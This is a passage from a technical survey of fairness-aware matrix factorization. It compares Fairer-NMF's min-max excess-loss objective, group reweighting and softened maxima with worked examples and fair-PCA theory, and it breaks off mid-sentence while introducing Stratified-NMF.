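Standard NMF adds up everyone's squared errors, so a group's influence grows with its headcount. Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov describe a version that averages the error within each group and gives each of the K groups a weight of 1/K. This needs no new algorithm, because the analyst can divide every record in a group by the square root of the group's headcount and run any standard NMF program on the result. Dividing by the norm of the group's data instead also removes the advantage of having records with large values.

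Weighting the two groups equally is enough to even out their errors in Example 2, where 900 people in group A have the record (1, 0), 100 people in group B have the record (0.8, 0.6), and the user allows one topic. B is at a disadvantage only because it is smaller, so with equal weights the topic lies midway between the groups and both have a relative error of 32%.

In Example 1 the groups also differ in structure. Group A has 900 people spread over three patterns, and group B has 100 people spread over two. Once the groups have equal weight, each of B's patterns carries half of its group's energy and each of A's carries only a third, so B's patterns get their topics first. With three topics, the best models under three objectives give these errors:

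| Objective | Relative error, A | Relative error, B |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest total error | 0% | 100% |
| Equal group weights | 82% | 0% |
| Smallest largest excess loss | 63% | 63% |

Equal weights therefore still produce an uneven model, which now misses two thirds of a group of 900. They would also not help the complex group in the simulation with two groups of 500, because those groups are already the same size. Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov likewise report that reweighting generally, but not always, made their models fairer.

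Unequal weights do not solve the problem either. If A has 60% of the weight in Example 1 and B has 40%, all five patterns have the same weighted energy. The balanced model in the last row then ties for best with many others, including the model that misses B completely. With slightly more weight on either group, the balanced model is no longer among the best. To single it out, the objective has to depend directly on which group is worst off.

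### The Fairer-NMF objective

Fairer-NMF looks for the nonnegative W and H that minimise

max over groups g of (‖X_g − W_g H‖ − E_g) / ‖X_g‖

The fraction is the group's relative excess loss. E_g is the group's standalone error, which the analyst estimates before fitting the shared model. This kind of objective is called *min-max*.

In Example 1, three topics can reproduce either group alone, so both standalone errors are zero and excess loss equals error. One optimal dictionary has a topic for feature 1, a topic for feature 4, and a topic that blends feature 2 with half as much of feature 5. It captures the equivalent of 1.8 of A's three patterns and 1.2 of B's two, which is 60% in each case. Each group therefore loses 40% of its energy, a relative error of 63%. No three-topic model can bring both losses below 40%, because three topics can capture at most the equivalent of three patterns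 across the two groups.

Fairer-NMF's objective works best in Example 3. Standard NMF with one topic gives group A an error of 84% and the much smaller group B an error of 45%, compared with 82% and zero when each group has its own model. Fairer-NMF changes the topic from (3, 0, 0, 1) to about (1.2, 0, 0, 1), which raises A's error to 90% and lowers B's to 8%, so both groups have an excess loss of 8 points. Minimising the largest raw error would instead raise B's error to at least 71%, because A's error is always the larger one near the optimum and the topic would therefore contain only A's features.

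### Why each group's weights need a separate fit

Minimising the largest excess loss determines the dictionary but not everyone's weights. Suppose Example 2 has a third group, C, whose members all have the record (0.95, 0.32). This record lies exactly midway between the other two, so the balanced topic can reproduce it perfectly. If the algorithm made all of C's weights 30% too small, C's error would rise from zero to 30%, but the largest excess loss would still be the 32% of groups A and B. Both solutions would therefore have the same objective value.

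Kassab and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, that each group's weights minimise that group's own error once the dictionary is fixed. This does not increase the other groups' errors, because one group's weights do not affect another group's reconstruction. C ends up with a lower loss than A and B, but Kassab and colleagues call such an inequality "free" because it does not raise another group's loss. The objective thus allows unequal losses whenever evening them out would only increase some group's loss.

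### Alternating minimisation

Kassab and colleagues give two algorithms. The slower one alternates between the dictionary and the weights, as standard alternating minimisation does, but it uses a different rule to choose the dictionary. With the weights fixed, it finds the smallest number t for which some nonnegative dictionary H satisfies

‖X_g − W_g H‖ ≤ t‖X_g‖ + E_g for every group g

The inequality rearranges the definition of excess loss, so t is the largest relative excess loss. Each inequality requires the length of a set of residuals, which are linear in H, to be at most an expression linear in t. This makes the step a *second-order cone program*, which standard software can solve to its true minimum. The algorithm then keeps the dictionary fixed and finds every person's weights by nonnegative least squares, as in standard NMF.

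Example 2 converges after one round. We start with the weights that suit the topic (1, 0), which are 1 for everyone in A and 0.8 for everyone in B. With that topic, A's error is zero and B's is 60%. Keeping these weights and solving for the best topic gives (1, 0.33), with an error of 33% for both groups. Refitting the weights changes all of them to 0.9 and lowers both errors to 32%.

Fairer-NMF lowers B's error from 56% under standard NMF to 32%, but raises A's from 5% to 32%. The share of total energy lost rises from 3.4% to 10%. The Fairer-NMF figures would be the same whether B had ten members or ten thousand, because the objective depends on the groups' relative errors and not on their sizes.

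Neither step can increase the largest excess loss. The dictionary step minimises it over all dictionaries, including the current one, and the weights step never increases any group's error. The loss therefore converges as the rounds continue. As with standard NMF, it may converge to a local minimum, so the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the fairest model.

### Multiplicative updates with changing group weights

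The faster algorithm adapts Lee and Seung's multiplicative updates. It keeps a count for each group, starting at zero, and repeats four steps:

1. Calculate each group's relative excess loss and find the group with the largest.
2. Add 1 to that group's count.
3. Multiply each group's data and weights by its count divided by the norm of its data, and apply the standard update for H to the rescaled tables.
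4. Apply the standard update for W to the original data.

The more often a group is worst off, the higher its count and the more influence it has on the dictionary. Only the ratios between the counts matter, because multiplying them all by the same number leaves the update for H unchanged. After k rounds, a group's share of the total count is the fraction of rounds in which it was worst off, and later rounds change that share less and less.

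Example 2 shows why we can't simply give all the weight to whichever group is currently worst off, even though that group alone determines the objective. Suppose, for simplicity, that every round fits the model completely. Fitting the topic to B gives A an error of 60%, so the next round fits the topic to A, which gives B an error of 60%. The topic keeps alternating between the two and never settles in the middle.

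With counts, the jumps shrink. The first round still fits the topic to B. In the second round A gets a count too, and the topic moves to the midpoint, 18.4° from A. The groups are now tied, and one of them has to get the next count. If it is always A, the topic swings to 6.3° in round three, returns to the midpoint in round four, swings only to 10.4° in round five and to 12.5° in round seven. (The influence of each group depends on the square of its count, because the algorithm squares the rescaled errors.)

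The real algorithm makes one small update per round instead of fitting the model completely, but it has the same problem. Kassab and colleagues compared the two ways of changing the weights on both their artificial datasets, with 100 trials each. When all the weight went to the worst-off group, the algorithm failed to reach a solution with low loss. The researchers chose the counting rule because it is simple and has no setting to tune, and they expect other gradual rules to work about as well.

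The third step is also approximate. Ideally it would minimise a weighted sum of the groups' relative errors, but the standard update needs squared errors, so the algorithm uses those. With L groups, the dictionary that minimises the squared version has a weighted sum of errors at most √L times the smallest possible, or about 1.4 times with two groups. The approximation probably matters less than this bound suggests, because a group left with a large error will gain influence in later rounds.

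Programming the algorithm exactly as published can cause a problem in the first round. Only one group has a count above zero then, so the update sets the dictionary to zero for every feature that nobody in that group has. Multiplicative updates can never raise an entry from zero, so the dictionary could never represent a group with entirely different features. The published results show that this did not happen in the experiments, and the code presumably includes a safeguard. Starting every count at 1 or keeping all entries slightly above zero would prevent the problem.

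### Results on artificial data

Kassab and colleagues tested both algorithms on the four datasets they had used for standard NMF. The first dataset has two groups of 500 people with no features in common: a complex group with six patterns and a simple group with three. Fairer-NMF gave the two groups comparable excess losses, although the multiplicative updates evened them out less well. The complex group still had the larger raw error with up to five topics, but the two errors were similar from six topics onwards.

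Those results agree with the best possible models, which we can again work out from the energy in each pattern:

| Topics | Complex group, standard | Complex group, min-max | Simple group, standard | Simple group, min-max | Largest excess loss, standard | Largest excess loss, min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 98% | 0% | 27% | 29 points | 27 points |
| 5 | 82% | 77% | 0% | 37% | 41 points | 37 points |
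| 6 | 71% | 58% | 0% | 58% | 71 points | 58 points |
| 8 | 41% | 33% | 0% | 33% | 41 points | 33 points |

With six topics, standard NMF gives each group three. Fairer-NMF gives the complex group four and the simple group two, so the reconstruction loses a third of each group's energy. With three topics, Fairer-NMF lowers the complex group's error by only 2 points and raises the simple group's by 27. A min-max objective permits this because it doesn't limit how much one group can lose for a small improvement in the worst-off group.

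The square root in the formula exaggerates this imbalance. Measured in energy, the simple group loses twice as much as the complex group gains, with either three or six topics. The square root also affects which model is best. If we instead divide squared excess losses by each group's energy, the best three-topic model gives the complex group a whole topic, and the errors are 91% for the complex group and 58% for the simple one. The choice between two reasonable formulas for excess loss can therefore matter as much as the choice of whether to use a min-max objective.

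In the second artificial dataset, groups 1 and 2 share their patterns (apart from noise in group 2) and group 3 has its own. Fairer-NMF found solutions in which all three groups had nearly the same error at every number of topics, so group 3 was no longer at a disadvantage from being outnumbered. But the multiplicative updates varied much more from run to run than alternating minimisation did, and with more topics they did not consistently equalise either the error or the excess loss of groups 1 and 3. Those two groups have the same structure, so a better search should have been able to produce similar values for both.

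### Results on real data

For the heart patients, both algorithms gave the group of 201 and the group of 96 similar excess losses. With up to five topics, standard NMF had reconstructed the two groups about equally well. Under Fairer-NMF, their errors resembled those of separate models, which generally reconstructed the smaller group slightly better. Equalising the excess losses therefore made the raw errors slightly less equal, and some patients had a higher error than under standard NMF.

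The newsgroups showed the same pattern on a larger scale. Standard NMF had given all six subjects errors of around 90%, with "Sale" the highest. Under Fairer-NMF, "Sale" had the lowest error, and the other subjects ranked in the same order as in their separate models. The excess losses were all very similar. When every group has the same excess loss, the groups' errors must differ by as much as their standalone errors do. With 20 topics, the standalone errors ranged from about 70% to 85%.

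Kassab and colleagues write that Fairer-NMF "is able to resolve this discrepancy", and by their measure it does, but a reader who wants every group described equally well could reasonably prefer the original model. Fairer-NMF also uses the standalone errors without checking them. If the error for "Sale" is too low because its own model fits noise, the algorithm will shift the dictionary towards "Sale" and away from the other subjects to reduce a loss that is overstated.

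The two algorithms did equally well on the real datasets, but alternating minimisation was much slower. On a 12-core desktop processor, it could easily take over an hour to factorise the newsgroup data once. The multiplicative updates never took more than 129 seconds. Much of the difference comes from the cone program. The solver Kassab and colleagues tried first sometimes failed on large problems, so they switched to another.

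They recommend the multiplicative updates for most purposes and alternating minimisation for small datasets or critical applications. Their results suggest that an analyst could also run the multiplicative updates many times and keep the model with the lowest maximum excess loss, because the updates are fast and their outcome depends only on the random start. Thirty of the slowest multiplicative runs would take about as long as one hour-long run of alternating minimisation.

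### Between the average and the worst group

Analysts do not have to choose between minimising the average error and minimising the worst. Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov use a softened maximum that covers the range in between. If z_g is group g's average squared error and w_g is its starting weight, they minimise

(1/α) log(sum over groups of w_g exp(α z_g))

The weights add up to 1, and the analyst chooses α. When α is close to zero, the formula gives the weighted average of the groups' errors, which is the standard objective if the weights follow group size. As α grows, the largest error dominates the sum, and the formula approaches the maximum. The formula is smooth, unlike the maximum, so ordinary gradient methods can minimise it.

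These are the best topics for Example 2 when the starting weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and z_g is the average squared error per person:

| α | Relative error, A | Relative error, B | Total energy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 5% | 56% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 14% | 48% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 24% | 39% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 30% | 33% | 9.2% |
| Unlimited | 32% | 32% | 10.0% |

The formula changes the groups' weights during fitting. At each step, a group's influence is proportional to w_g exp(α z_g), so groups with larger errors count for more. With α at 20, group B's share of the influence rises from 10% to about 40%. The starting weights matter less as α grows, which explains why Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov found that reweighting made little difference when α was high. The right value of α depends on the units of the data, because doubling every record quadruples every z_g. A value that worked on one dataset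 therefore can't be assumed to work on another.

Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov apply the formula to raw errors, so at high settings it can favour a group that is hard for any model to summarise. They mention relative costs as a possible extension, and an analyst could put excess losses into the same formula.

Xu and colleagues use a similar adjustable weight in their version of PCA, but apply it to excess loss. They minimise the average error plus λ times the largest excess loss, so raising λ protects the worst-off group more. If we apply the same sum to the squared errors in Example 2, the topic reaches the midpoint at λ = 0.8 and stays there at higher values, whereas with the softened maximum it only approaches the midpoint. They also describe an alternative in which the analyst sets a limit on the largest excess loss and minimises the average error within it. A limit may be easier to explain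 and defend than a value of λ because it is in the same units as the losses.

A partial correction may also work better on new people. Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov fitted k-means clustering to 70% of the people in each of three datasets and tested it on the other 30%, with the same group proportions in both parts. K-means assigns each person to one of several cluster centres, so it is like a factorisation with one topic per person. They tried 15 values of α, from one millionth to 100,000. In the data used for fitting, higher values reduced the gap between groups and increased the average error, as expected. This pattern did not always hold for the new people, and the strictest setting was not always the best. They advise choosing α by testing on people left out of the fit.

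NMF could plausibly behave the same way, because a strict min-max objective can give a group of 50 people as much influence on the dictionary as a group of 5,000. Chance features of those 50 records can then affect everybody's topics. But k-means is a different method, and nobody has published the equivalent test for Fairer-NMF.

### Unknown groups and unusual individuals

All these objectives require each person's group label. When the labels are missing, Kassab and colleagues suggest clustering people by their topic weights and treating the clusters as groups. Alternatively, the analyst could fit standard NMF, group people with similar reconstruction errors, apply Fairer-NMF to those groups, and repeat. They tested neither idea. Grouping by error would put everyone the first model reconstructed badly into one group, even if they had nothing else in common, and a few extra topics might not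 be enough to describe them.

In the extreme case, each person could be treated as a separate group. As Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov point out, a min-max objective then minimises the largest individual error. This avoids any dispute over group labels, but a single corrupted record could determine the dictionary for everyone.

*Distributionally robust* NMF also minimises a worst case, but usually across types of error in the data rather than across population groups. *Distributionally Robust and Multi-Objective Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis, Le and colleagues, 2019) considers an analyst who does not know whether to use squared error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence or another measure, each of which suits a different kind of noise. The method divides the error under each measure by the lowest error found using that measure alone, then minimises the largest of these ratios. Its algorithm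 gradually adds weight to whichever measure currently has the largest ratio, much as Fairer-NMF does with groups.

On ten audio recordings, models fitted using one of two error measures averaged about 150% to 190% above the lowest achievable error on the other. The robust model was only about 10% above the lowest achievable error on both. But each measure still adds up errors over the whole table, so the method gives small groups no special protection. Kassab and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, which would guard against both a bad choice of measure and poor reconstruction of a group.

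Some robust methods could reconstruct a minority even less accurately. *Distributionally robust nonnegative matrix factorization with self-paced adaptive multi-loss fusion* (Barkhoda, Seyedi and colleagues) combines several error measures with a procedure that starts with the easiest records, introduces harder ones gradually, and gives less weight to those with large residuals. This makes sense if the large residuals come from noise or faulty measurements, which the method is designed to handle. In Example 2, however, the people with large residuals are the members of group B, and their records are perfectly accurate. Reducing their weight would move the topic towards A and raise B's error from 56% towards 60%. The size of the residuals alone cannot distinguish a minority from a fault, so anyone who uses such a method should check whether the records with the lowest weights come disproportionately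 from one group.

### The people who end up worse off

The main objection to Fairer-NMF is that it makes the model worse for some people. In Example 2, reconstruction improves for 100 people and worsens for 900. The balanced model reconstructs everyone's record as (0.9, 0.3). If the features are breathlessness and low mood, it recovers half of group B's low mood, which standard NMF had almost erased, but it also shows some low mood in group A, whose members have none.

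Kassab and colleagues accept this point, and they chose "fairer" rather than "fair" for their title. They hope that small increases in error for some people will come with significant improvements for others. They argue that whether this trade-off is right depends on the application, and that analysts should measure each group's error whichever method they use.

That reply is correct but leaves most of the decision to the analyst. The hope is fulfilled in Example 3, where A's error rises by 6 points and B's falls by 37, but not in the simulation with a complex and a simple group, at least with three topics. The min-max objective cannot distinguish these cases because it depends only on the largest excess loss, not on how much the fit worsens for the other groups. The analyst can distinguish them by comparing every group's error before and after the change, or by trying a few settings of a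 softened objective.

Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov trace min-max objectives to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) for judging social arrangements by how the worst-off people fare. The comparison gives Fairer-NMF only limited support, because Rawls was concerned with how well off people are, whereas excess loss measures how much worse a group's reconstruction is than it could have been with a model fitted to that group alone. In the newsgroup data, for example, the group that Fairer-NMF helped most ended up with the best reconstruction of any group.

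Sharing the error evenly may not help researchers who use the topics as a list of the common forms of a disease. The balanced topic in Example 2 has three parts breathlessness to one part low mood, which matches no one's record in either group. The standard topic at least describes 900 people accurately. When groups have so little in common that one dictionary can only be a compromise like this, Kassab and colleagues say the analyst may prefer to treat them as separate populations.

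## What does evening out the cost do to overall accuracy, and can it be guaranteed?

For PCA, researchers have proved that the fairest shared model gives two groups equal excess losses, and that a small step towards that model usually reduces total accuracy very little. Both results also hold for NMF with one topic. With three topics, the equal-loss result can fail, and nobody has proved the accuracy result for NMF with more than one topic.

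### Equal losses for two groups

Samadi and colleagues prove that if two groups share a PCA model whose patterns minimise the larger excess loss (extra squared error per person), both groups have the same excess loss.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose group A had a larger excess loss than group B in the best shared model. A tiny change to the patterns changes both losses only slightly, so A's would still be larger. A tiny change that reduced A's loss would therefore improve the model, which is impossible because the model is already the best. So the patterns must be at a local minimum of A's error. In PCA, every local minimum of a group's error is the lowest possible error, so A's excess loss would be zero. But it can't be zero, because it is larger than B's, which can't be negative.

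PCA has no bad local minima because patterns can rotate freely. If the shared patterns don't include one of A's own best patterns, we can gradually turn a shared pattern towards it, and the energy captured from A rises throughout the turn. For example, suppose A has 3 units of energy horizontally and 1 vertically, with no correlation between them. A vertical pattern captures 1 unit. Turning it by 10° raises this to 1.06 units, by 45° to 2, and by 90° to 3.

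The theorem does not specify how large the common loss will be or which groups will be reconstructed less well to reach it. In the face photographs, women's excess loss under ordinary PCA was about five to ten times men's. Fair PCA brought both to a value roughly in the middle, so men's faces were reconstructed less well than before.

With three or more groups, the losses can differ even in the best model. When we added a group C midway between the groups in Example 2, A and B had errors of 32% and C had none.

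### Why the proof fails for NMF

NMF does have bad local minima, and they can make the fairest model unequal. Treat the four rows of Vavasis's table as people. As we saw, exactly two dictionaries of three topics reproduce them:

- P: (0, 0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0, 1)
- Q: (1, 0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 2, 1)

Group A consists of these four people and a fifth with the small record (0, 0, 0.1, 0.1), which P reproduces and Q does not. Group B consists of three people whose records are the topics of Q. Only Q reproduces B exactly. Each group would have zero error in its own model, so its excess loss equals its relative error.

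| Dictionary | Excess loss, A | Excess loss, B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 points | 27 points |
| Q | 0.7 points | 0 points |

Any dictionary that keeps B's loss below 0.7 points must be close to Q. Near Q, changes that would help A's fifth person soon hurt the other four, so A's loss stays at about 0.7 points. The fairest model is therefore almost identical to Q, and A loses more than B. In PCA, rotating the patterns gradually could reduce A's error at every step, but here the route from Q to P passes through dictionaries that are worse for A than either Q or P.

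The imbalance in this example is small, and Kassab and colleagues would call it "free" because increasing B's loss to match A's would not help A. But the imbalance shows that equal losses are not a reliable test of whether an NMF algorithm has found the fairest model.

### How many extra patterns does fairness need?

A fair PCA model can exist and still be hard to compute, so Samadi and colleagues make the computation easier by letting the model use fractions of patterns. A pattern with a share of one half captures half the energy it would if used in full. The shares must add up to r, the number of patterns the user wants. This relaxed problem is a *semidefinite program*, which has no bad local minima, so standard software can solve it.

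The solution may spread its shares over many patterns, so we reduce the number of fractional shares. With k groups, we hold k quantities fixed, namely the total of the shares and the losses of all groups but one. The remaining group's loss may fall but must not rise. If more than k shares are fractional, we can adjust them together within these limits until one reaches 0 or 1. Repeating this leaves at most k fractional shares. Together they add up to at least one full pattern, so the model needs at most r + k − 1 patterns. Its largest excess loss is no higher than the best possible with r patterns.

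Tantipongpipat, Samadi and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness*, reduced the number of extra patterns by rotating the fractional patterns as well as changing their shares. With f fractional patterns, this gives f(f + 1)/2 numbers to adjust instead of f, so the process can continue until f(f + 1)/2 is at most k. The number of extra patterns is then at most √(2k + ¼) − 3/2, rounded down.

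| Groups | Extra patterns, 2018 | Extra patterns, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 3 |
| 20 | 19 | 4 |

With two groups, at most one share can be fractional, and since the shares add up to a whole number, none is. An efficient algorithm can therefore find the fairest model for two groups with exactly r patterns, without the "one extra dimension" in the 2018 paper's title.

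If a user with more groups can't accept extra patterns, Tantipongpipat and colleagues suggest solving the problem for fewer patterns, so that the extra ones bring the total back up to r. With three groups and ten patterns, the variance captured from the worst-off group is then at least 90% of the best possible. This guarantee applies to maximising the smallest captured variance and does not extend to excess loss.

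### A small correction is cheap

Xu and colleagues, who add λ times the largest excess loss to the total error (a weighted average over the groups), prove that small values of λ have these effects under conditions discussed below:

fall in the largest excess loss ≈ 2ζλ

rise in total error ≈ ζλ²

The number ζ depends on the data. Halving λ halves the improvement for the worst-off group but cuts the loss in overall accuracy to a quarter, so the first small improvement for that group barely reduces overall accuracy.

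One of their examples has two groups, two features and one pattern. In group 1, both features have a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1. In group 2, the variances are 4 and 1 and the covariance is −1. Weighting the groups equally gives average variances of 3 and 1.5 and an average covariance of 0, so ordinary PCA's pattern is the first feature alone. The excess loss is then 1 for group 1 and 0.30 for group 2.

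Because this pattern minimises the total error, a small turn in either direction hardly changes the total. It is not the best pattern for group 1, though, so group 1's error changes steadily as the pattern turns. Turning it one degree towards the second feature reduces group 1's loss by 0.035 and raises the total error by only 0.0005. Here ζ is 2/3, and the exact results are as follows:

| λ | Total error | Largest excess loss | Cost per unit of reduction |
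|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.500 | 1.00 | – |
| 0.05 | 1.502 | 0.93 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 1.507 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 1.525 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 or more | 1.537 | 0.69 | 0.12 |

The two groups have equal losses once λ reaches about 0.25, as Samadi's theorem requires, and increasing the penalty further changes nothing. Making the losses equal raises the total error by 2.5%.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with three groups of 300, 150 and 100 people. With 30 features and λ at 0.5, the largest excess loss fell by 41% while the total error rose by about 2%. With 200 features, most of them pure noise, the loss fell by only 26%, because noise makes the patterns harder to estimate. (In the activity data, a λ of 0.1 cut the largest excess loss on test data by about 19% and raised the total error by 0.05%, although the three other age groups lost more.)

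### When the first improvement is not free

The result requires ordinary PCA to have a unique best set of patterns. It also requires that some small rotation of those patterns reduces the loss for every group tied for the largest excess loss. Otherwise ζ is zero, and a small penalty does not change the model.

Ties can cause this. In another example from Xu and colleagues, both groups have variances of 3 and 1, but the covariance is 1 in one group and −1 in the other. Ordinary PCA gives both groups an excess loss of 0.41. Turning the pattern either way helps one group and hurts the other, so a penalty of any size leaves the model unchanged.

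ζ is also zero when the groups have no features in common, as in Example 1, where the best three-topic model misses group B entirely. Suppose we turn the pattern for feature 3, which only A has, slightly towards feature 4, which only B has. The benefit to B and the cost to the total both grow with the square of the angle. For every unit by which B's average loss falls, the average error over everyone rises by half a unit, right from the start. The penalty therefore has no effect until λ reaches 0.5. The groups that a shared model misses most completely may be the ones for which the first improvement is not cheap.

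### Fair PCA as ordinary PCA with different weights

Xu and colleagues also show when fair PCA is simply ordinary PCA with adjusted group weights. If group g starts with weight q_g, its new weight is

(q_g + λα_g) / (1 + λ)

The numbers α_g are nonnegative, add up to 1 and are above zero only for groups with the largest excess loss. In the two-feature example with λ at 0.1, group 1 alone has the largest loss, so its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.545 and group 2's falls to 0.455.

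This requires that, at the new weights, the last pattern kept accounts for strictly more energy than the first one left out. In Example 1, all five patterns account for the same energy at the balanced solution, so no choice of weights could single out the balanced model.

Samadi and colleagues had already used reweighting to speed up their algorithm. They run ordinary PCA repeatedly, increasing the weight of whichever group is losing more, and average the results. This took 10 to 20 rounds in their experiments, and less than a minute with up to a thousand features. Fairer-NMF's faster algorithm also raises the weight of the worst-off group, but without a proof that it reaches the fairest model.

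Fair PCA can also be more stable than ordinary PCA. Tantipongpipat and colleagues simulated two groups that vary in perpendicular directions by almost the same amount. Ordinary PCA with one pattern followed whichever group happened to vary slightly more, so it switched between the groups from sample to sample. Fair PCA captured the same amount of variance from both groups every time.

### How hard is the problem with many groups?

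*On Socially Fair Low-Rank Approximation and Column Subset Selection* (2024) covers the model that minimises the worst group's raw error, with negative values allowed. Song, Vakilian and colleagues prove that getting within any constant factor of the smallest possible worst-group error is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error even within a thousand times the best.

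Their proof uses an extreme case in which each group is a single record and there are almost as many patterns as records. The task is then to find the flat surface through the origin that minimises the largest distance to any record. Earlier researchers had shown that this is hard. The proof does not apply to two or three large groups, because it needs the number of groups and the number of patterns to grow together. If both numbers are fixed, Song and colleagues give an algorithm that gets as close to the best error as the user likes, in time polynomial in the number of people.

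The hardness result is therefore compatible with the exact algorithm for two groups. It is also compatible with the extra-pattern bound, which covers raw error too, because that bound lets the model use more patterns than the benchmark. For 101 groups and 100 patterns, 12 extra patterns are enough. The guarantee of 90% of the best captured variance is compatible as well, because a model can meet it and still have a much larger error than the best model. If the best model captures 99% of a group's variance, a model that captures 90% of that amount leaves about 11% unexplained instead of 1%, so its squared error is about eleven times as large.

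Tantipongpipat and colleagues separately prove that fair PCA with only one pattern is NP-hard when the number of groups can grow with the number of features. The problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of groups and patterns.

### Building fair components one at a time

Ordinary PCA is *nested*, meaning that the best three patterns include the best two, so a user can add a pattern and keep the existing ones. Fair PCA is not nested. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and each person has only one feature. Group A has 4 units of energy in feature 1 and 3 in feature 3, and group B has 4 units in feature 2. The fairest single pattern blends features 1 and 2 equally, and each group loses 2 units more than it would with its own best single pattern.

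With two patterns, the fairest model uses feature 1 alone and a blend of features 2 and 3, and each group has an excess loss of 1.71 units. If we keep the original blend, the best second pattern is feature 3 and the excess loss stays at 2 units. None of these patterns has a negative entry, so the figures are the same for NMF.

Matakos, Ciaperoni and Mannila address this in *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (2025). According to Xu and colleagues, the method builds the fair components in sequence so that the sets stay nested, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. This helps users who have not decided how many patterns to use, but the example shows that it can make the worst-off group's loss higher than necessary.

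### What carries over to NMF

With one topic, the PCA results for uncentred data also apply to NMF. As with the leading PCA pattern, flipping the sign of negative entries never reduces the energy the pattern captures from any group. The fairest pattern can therefore always be nonnegative, in which case it is also the fairest topic.

One-topic NMF is easier than PCA on general data, because an efficient algorithm can find the fairest topic for any number of groups. If y_i is the square of the topic's entry for feature i, the energy captured from each group is a sum of terms √(y_i y_j) with nonnegative coefficients. Such a sum is concave, so the problem has no bad local minima. The hardness proof for a single PCA pattern does not apply, because it relies on data and patterns with negative entries.

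| Statement | NMF, one topic | NMF, several topics |
|---|---|---|
| The fairest model gives two groups equal excess losses | True | Can fail with three topics |
| Raising λ never increases the largest excess loss or lowers the total error | True | True for the best models |
| A small penalty has only a second-order cost | True under the PCA conditions | Unproved |
| The fairest model is an ordinary one with adjusted group weights | True under the PCA conditions | Can fail with three topics |
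| An efficient algorithm always finds the fairest model | True | False unless P = NP |

The statement about raising λ still holds because its proof only compares the best model at one value of λ with the best model at another, whatever kind of models they are. However, an NMF algorithm that stops at local minima may produce results that violate it.

Reweighting fails in the example with dictionaries P and Q. Group A alone has the largest loss, so the PCA formula for a very large λ would put almost all the weight on A. With those weights, ordinary NMF returns P, which raises B's loss to about 27 points.

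We can't expect an efficient algorithm for several topics even without a fairness requirement, because Vandaele showed that ordinary NMF is NP-hard with two topics. The extra-pattern bounds also have no known NMF counterpart, because their proofs depend on rotating patterns freely, and a rotated topic may have negative entries, which NMF does not allow.

For users, the most important open question is whether small improvements for the worst-off group cause only a second-order increase in total error. In Example 2, which has one topic, turning the topic from 3° to 4° reduces B's loss by 1.60 units and raises the total by only 0.31. With several topics, the same reasoning applies to dictionary entries above zero, because the total error is flat in those directions at its minimum. But many entries in an NMF dictionary are exactly zero and can only increase, and the total error may rise steadily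 as soon as they do. If the worst-off group needs those entries, even a small improvement for it can raise the total error appreciably. An analyst can measure this increase by raising that group's weight slightly, refitting from the current dictionary and comparing every group's error before and after.

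## When is it better not to share one model?

If a group has high excess loss, sharing one small dictionary may be the wrong choice. The analyst can instead fit separate models, allow more topics, or combine shared topics with something specific to each group. The best option depends mainly on how much the groups have in common and how many people are in each.

### Separate models

Fitting a separate model to each group means the groups no longer compete over one dictionary, but they also no longer share a set of topics. The Welsh heart study could compare death rates across ten disease clusters because the same ten patterns described every patient. Separate models for men and women would have produced twenty patterns, and the researchers would have had to match the men's patterns to the women's. Such matches are uncertain, because two dictionaries with no topic in common can each reconstruct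 even a single table exactly.

Separate models are also unreliable for small groups. Hansen, Grabski and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Probit Multi-Study Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Mutational Signatures*, studied seven types of cancer with 38 to 198 tumours each. They point out that separate analyses cannot use one type of cancer to help estimate a pattern it shares with another, which matters most when samples are few. Putting all the tumours in one table, however, ignores the differences between types.

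Outside knowledge can help a model fitted to a small group. *Bayesian Non-Negative Matrix Factorization with Correlated Mutation Type Probabilities for Mutational Signatures* (2025) used a database of known signatures to estimate which types of mutation tend to vary together, which made the results more accurate, especially with small samples. However, most groups of patients or survey respondents have no such database.

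Samadi and colleagues chose a single model partly because using different ones for different populations "raises legal and ethical concerns". They do not elaborate, but one likely concern is that the analyst must know a person's group to choose the model. Anti-discrimination law may forbid using sex or race this way in decisions such as lending. Samadi and colleagues also note that treating two groups equally might instead require different models, a possibility Lipton and colleagues raised in 2017. Fairer-NMF needs group labels to fit its dictionary, but anyone can then use the dictionary to describe a new person without knowing their group.

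### More topics

An analyst can also fit a separate model to each group and combine all the topics into one dictionary. If the analyst then refits everyone's weights, no group's error can exceed its standalone error, because each group could use its own topics and ignore the rest. New people don't need group labels. But the dictionary can get long. With 20 topics for each of the six newsgroup subjects, it would have 120. Some topics would probably be near-duplicates, and weight could move between them with almost no effect on the reconstruction, which makes the weights hard to interpret.

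Raising the rank of standard NMF is simpler than combining separate dictionaries but less dependable, because the extra topics may all go to the larger group. In the earlier example with 500 people in a complex group and 100 in a simple one, the best six-topic model uses every topic for the complex group. Combining two three-topic dictionaries also gives six topics, but it reproduces the simple group exactly and leaves the complex group with an error of 71%. Standard NMF needs nine topics to reproduce both groups.

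The number of topics needed to represent a small group depends on the patterns in the rest of the population. Suppose 100 people share a pattern that has no features in common with anyone else's, and every record has an energy of 1. If the other 10,000 people are spread evenly over 50 separate patterns, each of those patterns has 200 people, so the model needs 51 topics to include the small group's. If the others' patterns instead have 5,000 people, 2,500, 1,250 and so on, it needs only seven.

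### A shared part and a group-specific part

Chapman, Yaniv and Needell (2023), in *Stratified-NMF for Heterogeneous Data*, give each group one extra row of numbers, v_g, alongside the shared dictionary. Their method minimises

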